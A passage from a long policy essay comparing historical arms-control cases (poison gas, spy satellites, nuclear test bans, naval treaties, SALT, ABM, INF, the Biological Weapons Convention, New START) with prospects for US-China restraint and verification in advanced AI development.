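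Legro supports this with two other limits that both governments recognised at the start of the same war, on submarine attacks and on bombing. A 1936 agreement prohibited submarines from sinking merchant or passenger ships without first getting the people on board to safety. Hitler had ordered restraint, but the German submarine service had trained for attacks on trade, and on the day Britain declared war one of its submarines sank the passenger liner *Athenia*, killing 112 people. In August 1940 twelve German aircraft bombed London by mistake, and Britain, whose air force had long believed in strategic bombing, responded by bombing Berlin. Across seven cases involving submarines, bombers and gas, Legro finds that military culture correctly predicts the outcome in all seven, while the security dilemma clearly does so in only two.

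Seven situations from one war are a small sample, and a military's culture is easier to identify once its behaviour is known. Richard Price gives more weight to morality in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). He argues that decades of condemnation had set gas apart as a weapon that civilised states did not use, and that neither its military value nor the fear of reprisal fully explains why it was not used. Consistent with this view, Legro reports that American troops burned Japanese soldiers in caves with flamethrowers, while some people considered gas illegitimate for the same purpose.

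*Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020) offers the less flattering explanation that gas does not work well with modern methods of fighting. After tests in December 1939, however, British planners called gas a potential weapon of great value. The two explanations still overlap, because armies gain little by breaking a limit on a weapon they find awkward to use.

Britain and Germany did not use gas against each other during the Second World War, even as the German state collapsed. Iraq, however, used gas extensively against Iran in the 1980s. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 added the inspections that the Geneva Protocol had lacked.

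Advanced AI differs from poison gas mainly in how much governments want it. If British and German commanders had valued gas as highly as the United States and China value AI, the accidents at Jasło and Bari might have led to gas warfare.

### Reconnaissance satellites

Flying a spy plane over another country plainly violated its sovereignty, and in May 1960 Soviet forces shot down an American U-2. Less than four months later, the American satellite CORONA photographed the Soviet Union, and Moscow did not protest. Over the next few years, each superpower came to tolerate the other's spy satellites.

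The Soviet Union had accidentally helped to create the precedent in 1957, when Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, passed over other countries without their permission. Sislin and Caddell (2017), in *From U-2 to CORONA*, report that an American defence official welcomed this within days because it established that orbits were international. Khrushchev said privately in 1960 that objects without people in them did not bother him, and in July 1962 he told the American ambassador that he had seen Soviet satellite photographs. In September 1963 his government still publicly asked the United Nations to ban spying from space, although it had operated its own reconnaissance satellites since at least 1962. Muszyński-Sulima says Soviet protests ended in 1963.

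American silence about reconnaissance satellites made it easier for Moscow to keep quiet. A committee set up by President Kennedy advised against any public statement that would challenge the Soviet Union over the satellites, because Soviet leaders would then feel compelled to react to protect their prestige. Nitze, Charyk and colleagues (1962), in *Report by the Committee on Satellite Reconnaissance Policy*, suggested calling them "observation" or "photographic" satellites, avoiding publicity for anti-satellite weapons, and spreading the idea that attacks on another country's spacecraft in peacetime were illegal. Kennedy accepted the recommendations. The United States had worked hard to bring about an arrangement that looked as if it had arisen by itself.

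The limit was also easy to keep. At first the Soviet Union may have had no means of attacking a satellite, and Nitze and colleagues thought it might acquire them by 1963. By then both countries had satellites to lose. Sislin and Caddell conclude that each expected to gain more from free access to space than it lost by being watched. On that view neither had much reason to break the limit, so the case is weaker evidence about rivals who would each gain from cheating.

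The two governments formalized this tolerance in 1972. According to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, they promised in that year's agreements not to interfere with each other's "national technical means" of verification. These are the satellites, sensors and other remote instruments of its own that a state uses to monitor a rival without entering its territory.

States could extend the same tolerance to satellites that count a rival's data centres. They are less likely to tolerate spying inside a company's network, which is more like a U-2 flight. A spy in the network could also steal the model itself, whereas spy planes and satellites could only photograph missiles.

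### The nuclear test moratorium

From November 1958 until September 1961 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear weapons testing, although they had no treaty. Each government had publicly announced that it would hold back while the others did, but nothing bound it to do so. Meanwhile, their diplomats tried to negotiate a permanent ban in Geneva.

Each side tried to run the nuclear tests it wanted before the moratorium began. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell 2023) describes how Moscow announced its halt in March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests and just before a planned American series. President Eisenhower went ahead with the American series and expanded it. The Soviet Union then carried out 17 tests in September and October, and two more in the first days of November, after the moratorium was due to start. Eisenhower kept to the moratorium despite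 those last two tests, although a strict policy of tit for tat would have ended it in its first week.

The limit was simple, but checking whether the other side was keeping it became harder. American experts had expected to detect underground explosions of about 5 kilotons or more, but data from the last American tests before the pause raised the threshold to about 20 kilotons. To be confident of detecting smaller tests, the United States would need many more monitoring stations or inspections on Soviet soil. When he met Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961, Khrushchev would accept no more than three inspections a year.

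American intelligence had found no sign that the Soviet Union was cheating. In April 1961 it judged that Moscow had probably not tested in secret, because exposure would have damaged it politically. A month later Robert Komer, a White House adviser, wrote that the military case for testing again rested mainly on the growing risk of secret Soviet tests. The Americans had stretched the rules themselves in late 1959, when Eisenhower approved a series of tiny nuclear experiments, each with a yield of less than a pound of TNT.

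McDonnell identifies three conditions that favour such cooperation: neither side expects to fall behind because of it, leaders think in years or decades, and cheating is hard to hide. All three weakened as the moratorium went on. After the Vienna summit, Kennedy mainly wanted to make sure that the Soviet Union got the blame when the moratorium ended.

Moscow announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and did so two days later. The United States followed on 15 September, but its quick retaliation was not very effective. Historians cited by McDonnell found the American tests of little scientific use because the laboratories had prepared them at short notice with poor instruments. A state that prepares before it breaks a limit can gain an advantage even over a rival that responds within weeks. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that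 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It still allowed underground tests, which were the hardest to detect.

Plan A similarly begins with a halt to training new models while governments negotiate. Developers would have the same incentive to rush large projects before the halt. If the talks dragged on, each government would worry more about secret training, even if its spies had found none.

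### The Anglo-German naval race

Britain and Germany raced to build battleships for more than a decade before the First World War, even though these were some of the most visible weapons of their time. A battleship took two years or more to build, and from 1898 Germany set out its fleet programme in published laws. Britain also had more shipyards and more money, so it could answer any German increase.

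Even though shipbuilding was visible, Britain feared in 1909 that Germany was secretly building ahead of schedule, and it ordered eight large battleships in one year. In 1912 the British minister Richard Haldane went to Berlin to discuss a slowdown, but German leaders wanted a promise of British neutrality in return, which Britain would not give. Winston Churchill, who was in charge of the British navy, later proposed a year in which neither country would start a new battleship, but Germany did not accept.

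Britain and Germany had incompatible aims in their naval race. Britain depended on imported food and would not accept a German fleet nearly as large as its own. German leaders wanted a fleet strong enough to give them influence over Britain. When two players both prefer racing to the restraint on offer, a situation game theorists call deadlock, the threat of renewed racing cannot make restraint attractive. The naval race slowed only after 1912, when Germany began to spend more of its money on its army.

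Downs and colleagues distinguish arms races by what each side prefers, and the same distinction matters for AI. If the US government expects to win and prefers winning to an enforced tie, it will not hold back just because it has better information about Chinese data centres. Repeated interaction can produce restraint only if both sides would rather stop together than race.

### Arrangements that never formed

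These cases cannot show how often tacit restraint succeeds, because when two governments might have avoided an arms race but never noticed the chance, they usually left no evidence of it. The British railway memorandum of 1903 is a rare trace of such a missed opportunity, as it left out the case in which neither Britain nor Russia built railways.

An unused weapon is not always evidence of restraint. Neither superpower ever put a nuclear warhead into orbit, but they had little need to, because missiles on the ground could already reach their targets. Gas may also have gone unused partly because militaries had little need for it.

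A fairer test would start with limits that governments wanted beforehand and count how many held. Legro's comparison comes close to this. Britain and Germany entered the war hoping to restrain submarines, bombing and gas, and only the limit on gas held. McDonnell also deliberately included failures, such as Eisenhower's 1955 proposal that each superpower let the other photograph its territory from the air, which Moscow rejected within two weeks. But Legro's one success in three comes from a single war, and he chose the cases because their outcomes differed, so that rate can't be used to estimate the odds for AI.

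This problem is more severe in the nuclear case, because if deterrence had failed completely, few historians might have survived to study it.

### How AI compares

The cases are few and uneven, but they suggest that restraint lasts longest where rivals can recognise a simple limit, see a breach and retaliate quickly, and where one breach cannot decide the contest. None of these conditions reliably holds for advanced AI.

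| Case | Visibility of a breach | Simple limit | Speed of retaliation | Decisive gain from one breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack | Immediate | Yes | Minutes to hours | Not against a secure second strike |
| Battlefield gas | High, but blame could be unclear | Yes | Days | Unlikely |
| Satellites | High for a physical attack | Yes | Slow until both had anti-satellite weapons | No |
| Nuclear tests | High in the air, low for small tests underground | Yes | Two weeks in 1961 | No |
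| Battleships | High, over months or years | No agreed ratio | Years | No |
| Advanced AI | High for large buildings, low for research | None yet for development | Uncertain | Possible |

In 1949 American aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive dust on paper filters, and even then some senior officials in Washington refused to believe it. According to the Modern War Institute essay, nothing similar is likely to reveal the first superintelligence. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check for themselves, while AI has no equivalent that would detect harmful behaviour in advance. A government might see a rival stop building data centres, but it could not easily see whether researchers inside the existing ones had found a better algorithm. Restraint therefore requires more patience, as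 it does in the repeated game when players can cheat secretly.

The limit cannot be "no AI", because both countries already use AI throughout their economies. A limit on AI's abilities, like a limit of "some gas", would leave each side guessing where the other drew the line. Some narrower limits are simpler. Washington and Beijing have both said more than once that humans will keep control of decisions about nuclear weapons. The Modern War Institute essay suggests that nuclear powers might also tacitly agree not to tamper with AI connected to each other's nuclear forces, for fear of disabling its safeguards. Outsiders could not easily verify compliance with either limit, but each government would have its own reasons to keep both, much as the British and German armies had with gas.

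Governments also have to control whatever they use as a signal. Fujimoto and Benz point out that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead the development of AI. If an American company began a huge training run while the US government was trying to show restraint, China might reasonably think that the US government had changed its mind. The US government would have to restrain its own companies before China could learn anything from its restraint.

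Whether a single breach could be decisive depends on how AI progresses. If progress is gradual, as Mazarr expects, each breach would bring a small advantage and leave the other side time to respond, so patient rivals could sustain a limit for years. If a lead of a few months could be decisive, *q* would be high, and the patience that sustained other limits would not be enough. Even a government that thinks gradual progress more likely may value the future too little to keep to a limit if it expects the race to end in two or three years. Tacit restraint is therefore most likely to hold while AGI still seems distant, and over particular uses of AI that neither side much wants. It is least likely to hold in the last stage of a race to superintelligence, when states would need it most.

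## Agreements between states that distrusted each other

Rivals that cannot rely on tacit limits can agree to written ones. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies, meant to make war less likely, less destructive if it came, and cheaper to prepare for. Such cooperation requires only that two states share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants. It does not require fewer weapons, since forces that can survive an attack might make war less likely than smaller but more exposed ones would.

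Governments that expected each other to cheat have reached agreements several times, with very mixed results. The results depended heavily on what they chose to limit, how well each could check the other's compliance, and what a cheater stood to gain.

### The naval ratio of 1922

Britain and Germany failed to agree on a ratio between their fleets before the First World War, but in February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed on one for theirs. The Washington Naval Treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and with a few exceptions the five countries would start none for ten years. Governments scrapped ships already under construction.

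Japan had wanted seven-tenths of the American tonnage, which its planners thought enough to defeat an American fleet that had just crossed the Pacific. American codebreakers read Tokyo's telegrams to its delegation and learned that Japan would settle for six-tenths. In return for Japan accepting that ratio, the United States and Britain promised not to build new bases or fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. Without those bases, neither could easily fight near Japan, so each navy had the advantage in its own waters.

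The treaty provided for no inspectors. The signatories could keep track of each other's battleships through naval attachés and published budgets, but they could not establish a ship's exact weight this way. The Italian cruiser *Gorizia* exceeded the treaty's 10,000-ton limit, and the British confirmed this in 1936 only because the ship needed repairs at Gibraltar.

A bigger problem was that the rivalry moved to other ships. The treaty capped the size of cruisers but not their number, so navies built cruisers of the maximum size. A conference in Geneva failed to limit them in 1927. Another in London succeeded in 1930, but an ultranationalist then fatally shot the Japanese prime minister who had accepted its terms. Navies also turned unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into aircraft carriers, as the treaty allowed. Two of Japan's conversions, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part in the attack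 on Pearl Harbor.

Japan openly gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty. The treaty lapsed two years later, and in November 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed. The notice period gave the other parties time to prepare, but such time is of little use to a government that will not fund the preparations. The United States had spent much of the previous decade building fewer ships than the treaty permitted, and Congress authorised a fleet of full treaty strength only in 1934.

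### Limits that outsiders could check

After the test moratorium collapsed in 1961, American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a complete ban on nuclear testing because they disagreed over inspections. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and Khrushchev would accept no more than three. They avoided the dispute by banning only tests that each could detect from outside the other's territory. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 left underground tests legal, provided that no radioactive debris crossed the testing country's borders. A week after it took effect that October, the United States launched the first two Vela satellites, which carried instruments for detecting nuclear explosions in space.

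A state that cheated on the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty would have gained little, because the underground tests the treaty allowed could teach it most of what it wanted to know. For the same reason, the treaty did little to slow the development of weapons, and both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before. It did greatly reduce radioactive fallout. The American military chiefs supported the treaty on several conditions, including that the country stay ready to resume atmospheric testing quickly, because they did not want to repeat the hurried tests of 1961.

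In May 1972, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced a five-year freeze on the number of American and Soviet launchers for offensive missiles, meaning silos on land and launch tubes on submarines. Congressional Research Service (1982) notes that the negotiators limited launchers rather than missiles or warheads partly because launchers were easier to monitor. A satellite could photograph a silo but could not count the warheads inside a missile's nose cone. Both countries then fitted more warheads to each missile, much as navies in the 1920s had turned to cruisers after a treaty limited their battleships.

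SALT II, which the two governments signed in 1979 but the United States never ratified, tried to close this gap without requiring either side to look inside the other's weapons. Under its counting rules, if one side had tested a type of missile with ten warheads, for example, every missile of that type counted as carrying ten. The two sides also agreed to build visible differences into some weapons so that satellites could tell them apart.

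A cap on the number of large data centres would be a modern equivalent of the cap on silos. It would have the same weakness, because companies could still compete through better chips and algorithms.

### A treaty to preserve vulnerability

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty on the same day as SALT I. It barred each side from defending its whole territory against long-range missiles, but allowed each two small sites with up to 100 interceptors per site. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each.

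A ban on missile defences can make sense because a defence is most useful to a state that attacks first. Suppose a state has 2,000 warheads and its rival has a defence that stops 90 per cent of those that arrive. If the state fires first, 200 warheads get through, far too many for the rival to accept. But if the rival strikes first and destroys 95 per cent of the warheads, the defence faces only 100, and ten get through. The defence therefore gives the state without it a reason to build more missiles in peacetime and to fire them early in a crisis.

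Before the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union had already become vulnerable to each other without planning it, because warheads and decoys cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them. But neither government could be sure that this would last, or that the other would not try to escape it. The treaty helped preserve mutual vulnerability by reducing the fear of such an attempt, which also weakened one reason for building more missiles. Vulnerability in turn made the treaty easier to keep, because if one side had cheated, the other could have added warheads faster than the cheater added interceptors. Cheating would also have been hard to hide, since a nationwide defence needed huge radars that took years to build and that satellites could see.

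The treaty also survived a violation. It required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country and face outwards, because one deep inside could help to direct interceptors. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The two sides had a joint body for such disputes, the Standing Consultative Commission. The American commissioner, Robert Buchheim, had told the U.S. Senate about its work on agreements already in force (1979). The commission did not settle the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar.

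Washington increased the pressure in stages. It told its delegation to a later review of the treaty to say that the radar called the treaty's viability into question, according to instructions printed in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*. Other instructions, held by the Reagan Library, ruled out any new strategic arms agreement until Moscow resolved the issue. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty, and the Soviet Union then dismantled it. The United States had time to spend six years on the dispute because one radar defended very little without a large force of interceptors.

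Changes in technology and policy damaged the treaty more than the radar did. In June 1989 the national security adviser, Scowcroft, sent President Bush a set of papers on the talks (*Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, 1989). The United States claimed the right to test new kinds of missile defence in space, under a broad reading of the treaty that Moscow rejected. American officials also opposed limits on sensors in orbit, arguing that nobody could verify them because satellites that warned of an attack were becoming hard to tell apart from satellites that could do the work of a banned radar.

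In December 2001 the United States gave the six months' notice required to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, saying that it needed defences against smaller states and terrorists. It left in June 2002, when the treaty was thirty years old. The United States was by then the stronger party and no longer thought that limiting missile defences served its interests.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

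The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846. The Soviet Union destroyed more because it had more; according to the National Academies, Soviet forces far outnumbered NATO's in this class of missile.

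The Soviet Union had resisted inspections on its territory for decades, but it now accepted several kinds. Inspectors checked each side's declared numbers, watched the missiles being destroyed and could visit declared sites at short notice. Up to 30 American inspectors could also stay outside the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals region, to check what came out. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

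Votkinsk needed continuous monitoring because it assembled the SS-25, a permitted missile that closely resembled the banned SS-20. According to Fujimoto and Benz, experts developed radiation detectors that distinguished the two by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Inspectors could tell which missile they had without taking a warhead apart, which eased the usual fear that inspection gives away secrets.

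Hiding a few SS-20 missiles would not have gained the Soviet Union much, since its longer-range missiles could hit the same European cities. The INF Treaty allowed inspections for only thirteen years after it took effect, so they ended in 2001.

In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and accused the United States of placing launchers in Romania that could fire such missiles. Years of complaints did not resolve the dispute, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019. It also objected that China, which had never joined, could build as many of these missiles as it liked. Inspectors at declared missile sites might not have found a new missile being developed elsewhere, so the end of inspections does not fully explain the treaty's failure. But the two governments also had no agreed way to examine the missile and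 settle the dispute.

### A ban without inspection

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, banned the development, production and stockpiling of a whole class of weapons. It provided for no inspections. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, and the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the United States suspected the truth but could not prove it. A Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik,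 revealed the scale of the programme when he defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

Secrecy also misled Soviet officials about the American programme. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a senior official at the Soviet agency Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were lying. He changed his mind after visiting American sites in December 1991. Inspections twenty years earlier might have exposed the Soviet programme, but they might also have removed one of the reasons for it.

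The test ban of 1963 and the agreements of 1972 also had no inspectors, so the lack of inspectors does not by itself explain the failure. The difference is that silos and radars are visible to satellites, whereas a weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory. Katzke and Futerman argue that verification has historically worked where a weapon was easy to distinguish from civilian technology and was not part of the wider economy. That describes missiles but not biology. AI is closer to biology in this respect, because much AI research takes place in ordinary companies, on equipment with many legitimate uses.

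| Agreement | Limit | Means of checking | Gain from cheating | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Mainly battleships and aircraft carriers | Attachés, published plans, spying | Small while rivals could build in reply | Japan gave notice in 1934; lapsed in 1936 |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | All nuclear tests except underground | Remote sensors | Small, because underground tests were legal | Still in force |
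| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | Launchers and missile defences | Satellites and other remote sensors | Small while the rival could add warheads | Launcher freeze expired in 1977; United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles of medium range | Satellites, plus inspectors until 2001 | Small, because other missiles could hit the same targets | United States withdrew in 2019 |
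| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | None beyond each state's own intelligence | Uncertain, possibly large | Still in force; the Soviet Union secretly broke it |

An agreement's survival is a poor measure of its success. The most badly violated of the five agreements is still in force, while the INF Treaty collapsed only after the two sides had eliminated every missile they had declared.

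### Three questions about cheating

In 1989 the Bush administration reviewed the draft of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which would cut each side to 1,600 missiles and heavy bombers. According to Gan, the American assessment of its verification separated three tasks: collecting information to detect cheating, judging whether the cheating would matter strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time.

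According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States has considered a treaty effectively verifiable if the country could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. This standard is much easier to meet than detecting every violation. The same inspections can therefore be adequate for one weapon and useless for another.

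Critics thought the standard made it too easy to excuse Soviet conduct. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that Soviet violations had gone undeterred and were often militarily significant, citing the SS-25 missile and new tracking radars. The foundation's earlier *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) warned that incremental violations could alter the military balance. That danger is real, since a government that dismisses each small breach as insignificant may never respond. Delaney describes similar salami tactics for AI.

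The second question came up again in 2010, during the Senate's debate on New START. The Washington Times (2010) reported that General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American nuclear forces, agreed with a State Department finding that Russian cheating would matter little. Senator John McCain asked what the point of a treaty was in that case. Chilton then clarified that cheating would have an effect, but that the United States would detect significant cheating.

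McCain had found a real difficulty. If a state's forces can survive almost anything its rival might secretly build, a treaty is safe to sign but adds less to the state's security. But if secret cheating could be decisive, a treaty would be worth far more, and the state would need near certainty of its rival's compliance before signing. In *House of Cards* (1992), the British-American strategist Colin Gray based his case against arms control on a similar paradox.

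The United States had made its missiles hard to destroy years before it signed SALT I, so it could tolerate some uncertainty about Soviet numbers. Resilience could make similar uncertainty tolerable in an agreement on AI. A government whose nuclear forces and power grid could withstand attacks using a rival's best AI would not need inspectors to find every hidden chip.

Inspections can also make cheating less attractive without catching anyone. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* sets out a framework in which inspections affect both the probability of detection and the value of evasion. Suppose undetected cheating is worth *V*, the penalty if caught is *P*, and the probability of detection is *d*. Cheating is worthwhile only if (1 − *d*)*V* is greater than *dP*, so inspectors deter it if *d* is at least *V*/(*V* + *P*). If *V* is 10 and *P* is 6, they need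 a 62.5 per cent chance of detection. If the threat of short-notice visits forces the cheater to hide its missiles in tunnels, where it cannot test them or train with them, *V* might fall to 4, and a 40 per cent chance of detection would be enough.

START, which Bush and Gorbachev signed in July 1991, combined many such measures. The Federation of American Scientists' *START* (1991) lists data exchanges, twelve types of inspection and exhibition, continuous monitoring of factories that assembled mobile missiles, and a ban on withholding the radio data that missiles transmit during flight tests. But two years before the signing, Scowcroft had written of the treaty's "inherent verification uncertainties". He had told Bush that the aim should be stability and a lower risk of war, "not reductions per se". Schelling had complained in 1985 that negotiators had come to focus too much on the number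 of weapons and too little on which kinds made war more likely.

### After New START

New START took effect in 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It allowed up to 18 inspections a year, including some in which inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation but promised to keep within the limits. The treaty expired in February 2026.

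Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal under which the United States and Russia would do nothing drastic for six months while they discussed a successor to the treaty. If the deal existed, it achieved little. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that by August Moscow's offer to keep the treaty's main limits had produced no result. Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and a source told the newspaper that there was no dialogue. DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026) reported that in late September the Kremlin's spokesman was still complaining that negotiations had not begun.

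Each side has an interest in blaming the other. In *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), published by the state outlet Sputnik, a Russian diplomat said Washington had let the treaty lapse to use its "breakaway nuclear capability". He apparently meant stored warheads that the United States could put back on existing missiles. Russia has stored warheads too, and satellites cannot count the warheads inside a missile. Either country could therefore exceed the old limits without much visible construction, and New START's inspections were the best way to detect this.

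Official statements became friendlier in the autumn. RIA Novosti's *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений* (2026) reported in November that the American ambassador to NATO thought a new treaty with all the nuclear powers was possible. A few days later the American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen. Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, another Sputnik report, wrote that they had agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war. This may help to open talks, but it does not limit any weapons.

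When the launcher freeze of 1972 expired in October 1977, the United States and the Soviet Union publicly said they would keep to it while they negotiated SALT II. The nearest equivalent in 2026 was the reported handshake. China also makes a new treaty harder to design. It has long refused to join talks between the United States and Russia because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. A ceiling high enough for Washington and Moscow would also not restrain Beijing.

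### Whether the treaties caused the restraint

States may sign only treaties that require what they already intended to do. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that high compliance is weak evidence that treaties constrain states, because most treaties require little change in behaviour. If so, high compliance with past agreements would be very weak evidence that the United States and China would comply with a treaty that required them to give up something they badly wanted.

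The Biological Weapons Convention fits this argument best. The United States had ended its biological weapons program before the treaty existed, and the Soviet Union continued its own after signing, so the treaty hardly changed what either did. The test ban mostly moved tests underground. SALT I capped a Soviet build-up that was still under way, but the United States had already stopped adding launchers.

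The argument works less well for the Washington and INF treaties. Under the Washington treaty, navies scrapped half-built battleships they had planned to finish. Under the INF treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States and let Americans watch the gates of a missile factory, and it had no obvious reason to do either without the treaty. But Gorbachev was changing Soviet policy anyway, and in December 1988 he announced a cut of half a million troops without asking for anything in return.

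In the autumn of 1991, Bush and Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, without signing a treaty or arranging inspections. Both countries made deep cuts, which supports the view that willing governments can disarm without a treaty. But the United States could not confirm how many weapons Russia had kept, and the two countries still disagreed about it decades later. Under the INF Treaty, by contrast, each side had watched the other destroy its declared missiles, and this inspection mattered most after relations worsened.

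The way agreements ended is harder to interpret. Japan began building its giant battleships soon after the naval limits lapsed, which suggests that the limits had held it back. But the same nationalist politics led Japan both to withdraw from the naval treaties and to build the ships. After the United States announced that it would leave the ABM Treaty, no immediate arms race followed, and in 2002 it agreed with Russia to cut both countries' deployed warheads further. Russia later developed weapons such as the Poseidon torpedo partly in response to American defences, so the US withdrawal may have contributed to arms competition years later.

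The claim that states "would have held back anyway" can also mean either that they preferred mutual restraint or that they would have held back without an agreement. In the first stag hunt described earlier, a state that thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to hold back will race, even though it would prefer mutual restraint. If an agreement with inspections raises each side's estimate to 75 per cent, above the two-thirds threshold, both can hold back. Such an agreement requires neither state to do anything it does not want to do, but without it both would have raced. The objection succeeds against treaties between states that would have acted the same way whatever they believed about each other, as the United States did when it gave up biological weapons unilaterally.

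An agreement to delay superintelligence would require states to give up more than the test ban or SALT I did. Downs and his co-authors found that the more a treaty requires states to give up, the more enforcement it needs. The Washington and INF treaties are better precedents because they required governments to destroy expensive weapons. They remained in force for about 13 and 31 years respectively, longer than the ten-year delay in Plan A, but battleships and missiles changed much more slowly than AI does.

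## What rivals can see of each other's AI work

AI research is harder to observe than battleships or missile silos, yet all three positions on stability require governments to follow a rival's progress. A state that relies on sabotage has to know when the rival is bidding for dominance. A resilient state has to know which attacks to prepare for and whether it is falling decisively behind. A state that signs an agreement has to catch cheating in time to respond.

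The quality of information a state needs about a rival's AI work depends on the state's strategy. A resilient state can misjudge its rival's progress by some months and survive. A party to an agreement needs to know reliably whether the rival has broken a particular rule, and the rival may help it find out. A state planning sabotage has the hardest task, because it has to act on a forecast while the project's owner tries to hide the evidence.

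### Missed breakouts and false alarms

A government watching a rival can miss a real breakout or raise a false alarm, as AI Frontiers points out in its critique of MAIM. It could miss a breakout if, for example, its spies fail to notice a powerful new design for AI models. It could raise a false alarm if it misreads what it sees. The United States, for instance, might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that China was surging ahead when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service.

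If breakouts are rare, most alarms will be false even when intelligence is good. Suppose an agency assesses 1,000 large AI projects, of which ten are real attempts at a breakout. It flags nine of the ten, but also 5 per cent of the 990 harmless projects, or about 50. The agency judges about 95 per cent of the projects correctly, but only about 15 per cent of its alarms are real.

A stricter standard of evidence would produce fewer false alarms but miss more breakouts. If the agency wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of harmless projects but caught six of the ten breakouts, about 38 per cent of its alarms would be real. A second source of information would help more. If it were as accurate as the first and independent of it, about three-quarters of the alarms that both sources raised would be real. But the sources are unlikely to be independent. A harmless cloud project would involve chip purchases,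 new buildings and greater demand for electricity, so it could mislead several kinds of observer at once.

Under the earlier rule for sabotage, a government that thought its rival had a 40 per cent chance of dominance could accept a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war. If its only evidence is one of these alarms, with a 15 per cent chance of being real, and harmless projects cannot bring dominance, the acceptable risk falls to about 1.5 per cent, which is a reason to wait and look again. However, a government that thought any real breakout would succeed, and that subjugation was as bad as nuclear war, would accept a risk of nearly 8 per cent on the same alarm, even though the alarm was probably false. Knowing this, its rival might strike first.

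AI Frontiers gives several reasons to expect high error rates when states judge a rival's AI progress. Observers can track chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms and more efficient use of data. The work is spread over at least a dozen American companies and many sites. A state that feared sabotage could spread false information to make its programme look less advanced. Spying to measure a rival's progress is also hard to tell apart from spying to steal its research, so monitoring could itself cause a confrontation.

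Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. DeepSeek had needed much less infrastructure than American companies used for their leading models. This shows that counting chips can mislead, but DeepSeek had not hidden R1. American intelligence had apparently not watched the company closely enough, and a government can correct that more easily than it can find a secret project.

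Even with better access, rivals may struggle to judge each other's models. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that abilities that could speed up AI research are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). METR was testing publicly available models, whereas a foreign intelligence agency would have to judge models it could not run.

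### How inspection can expose a state

A government could reassure its rival by letting inspectors in. Governments seldom do this, even though arms races are expensive and enough inspection would reveal cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is because inspectors learn other things too. For example, a visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack the base.

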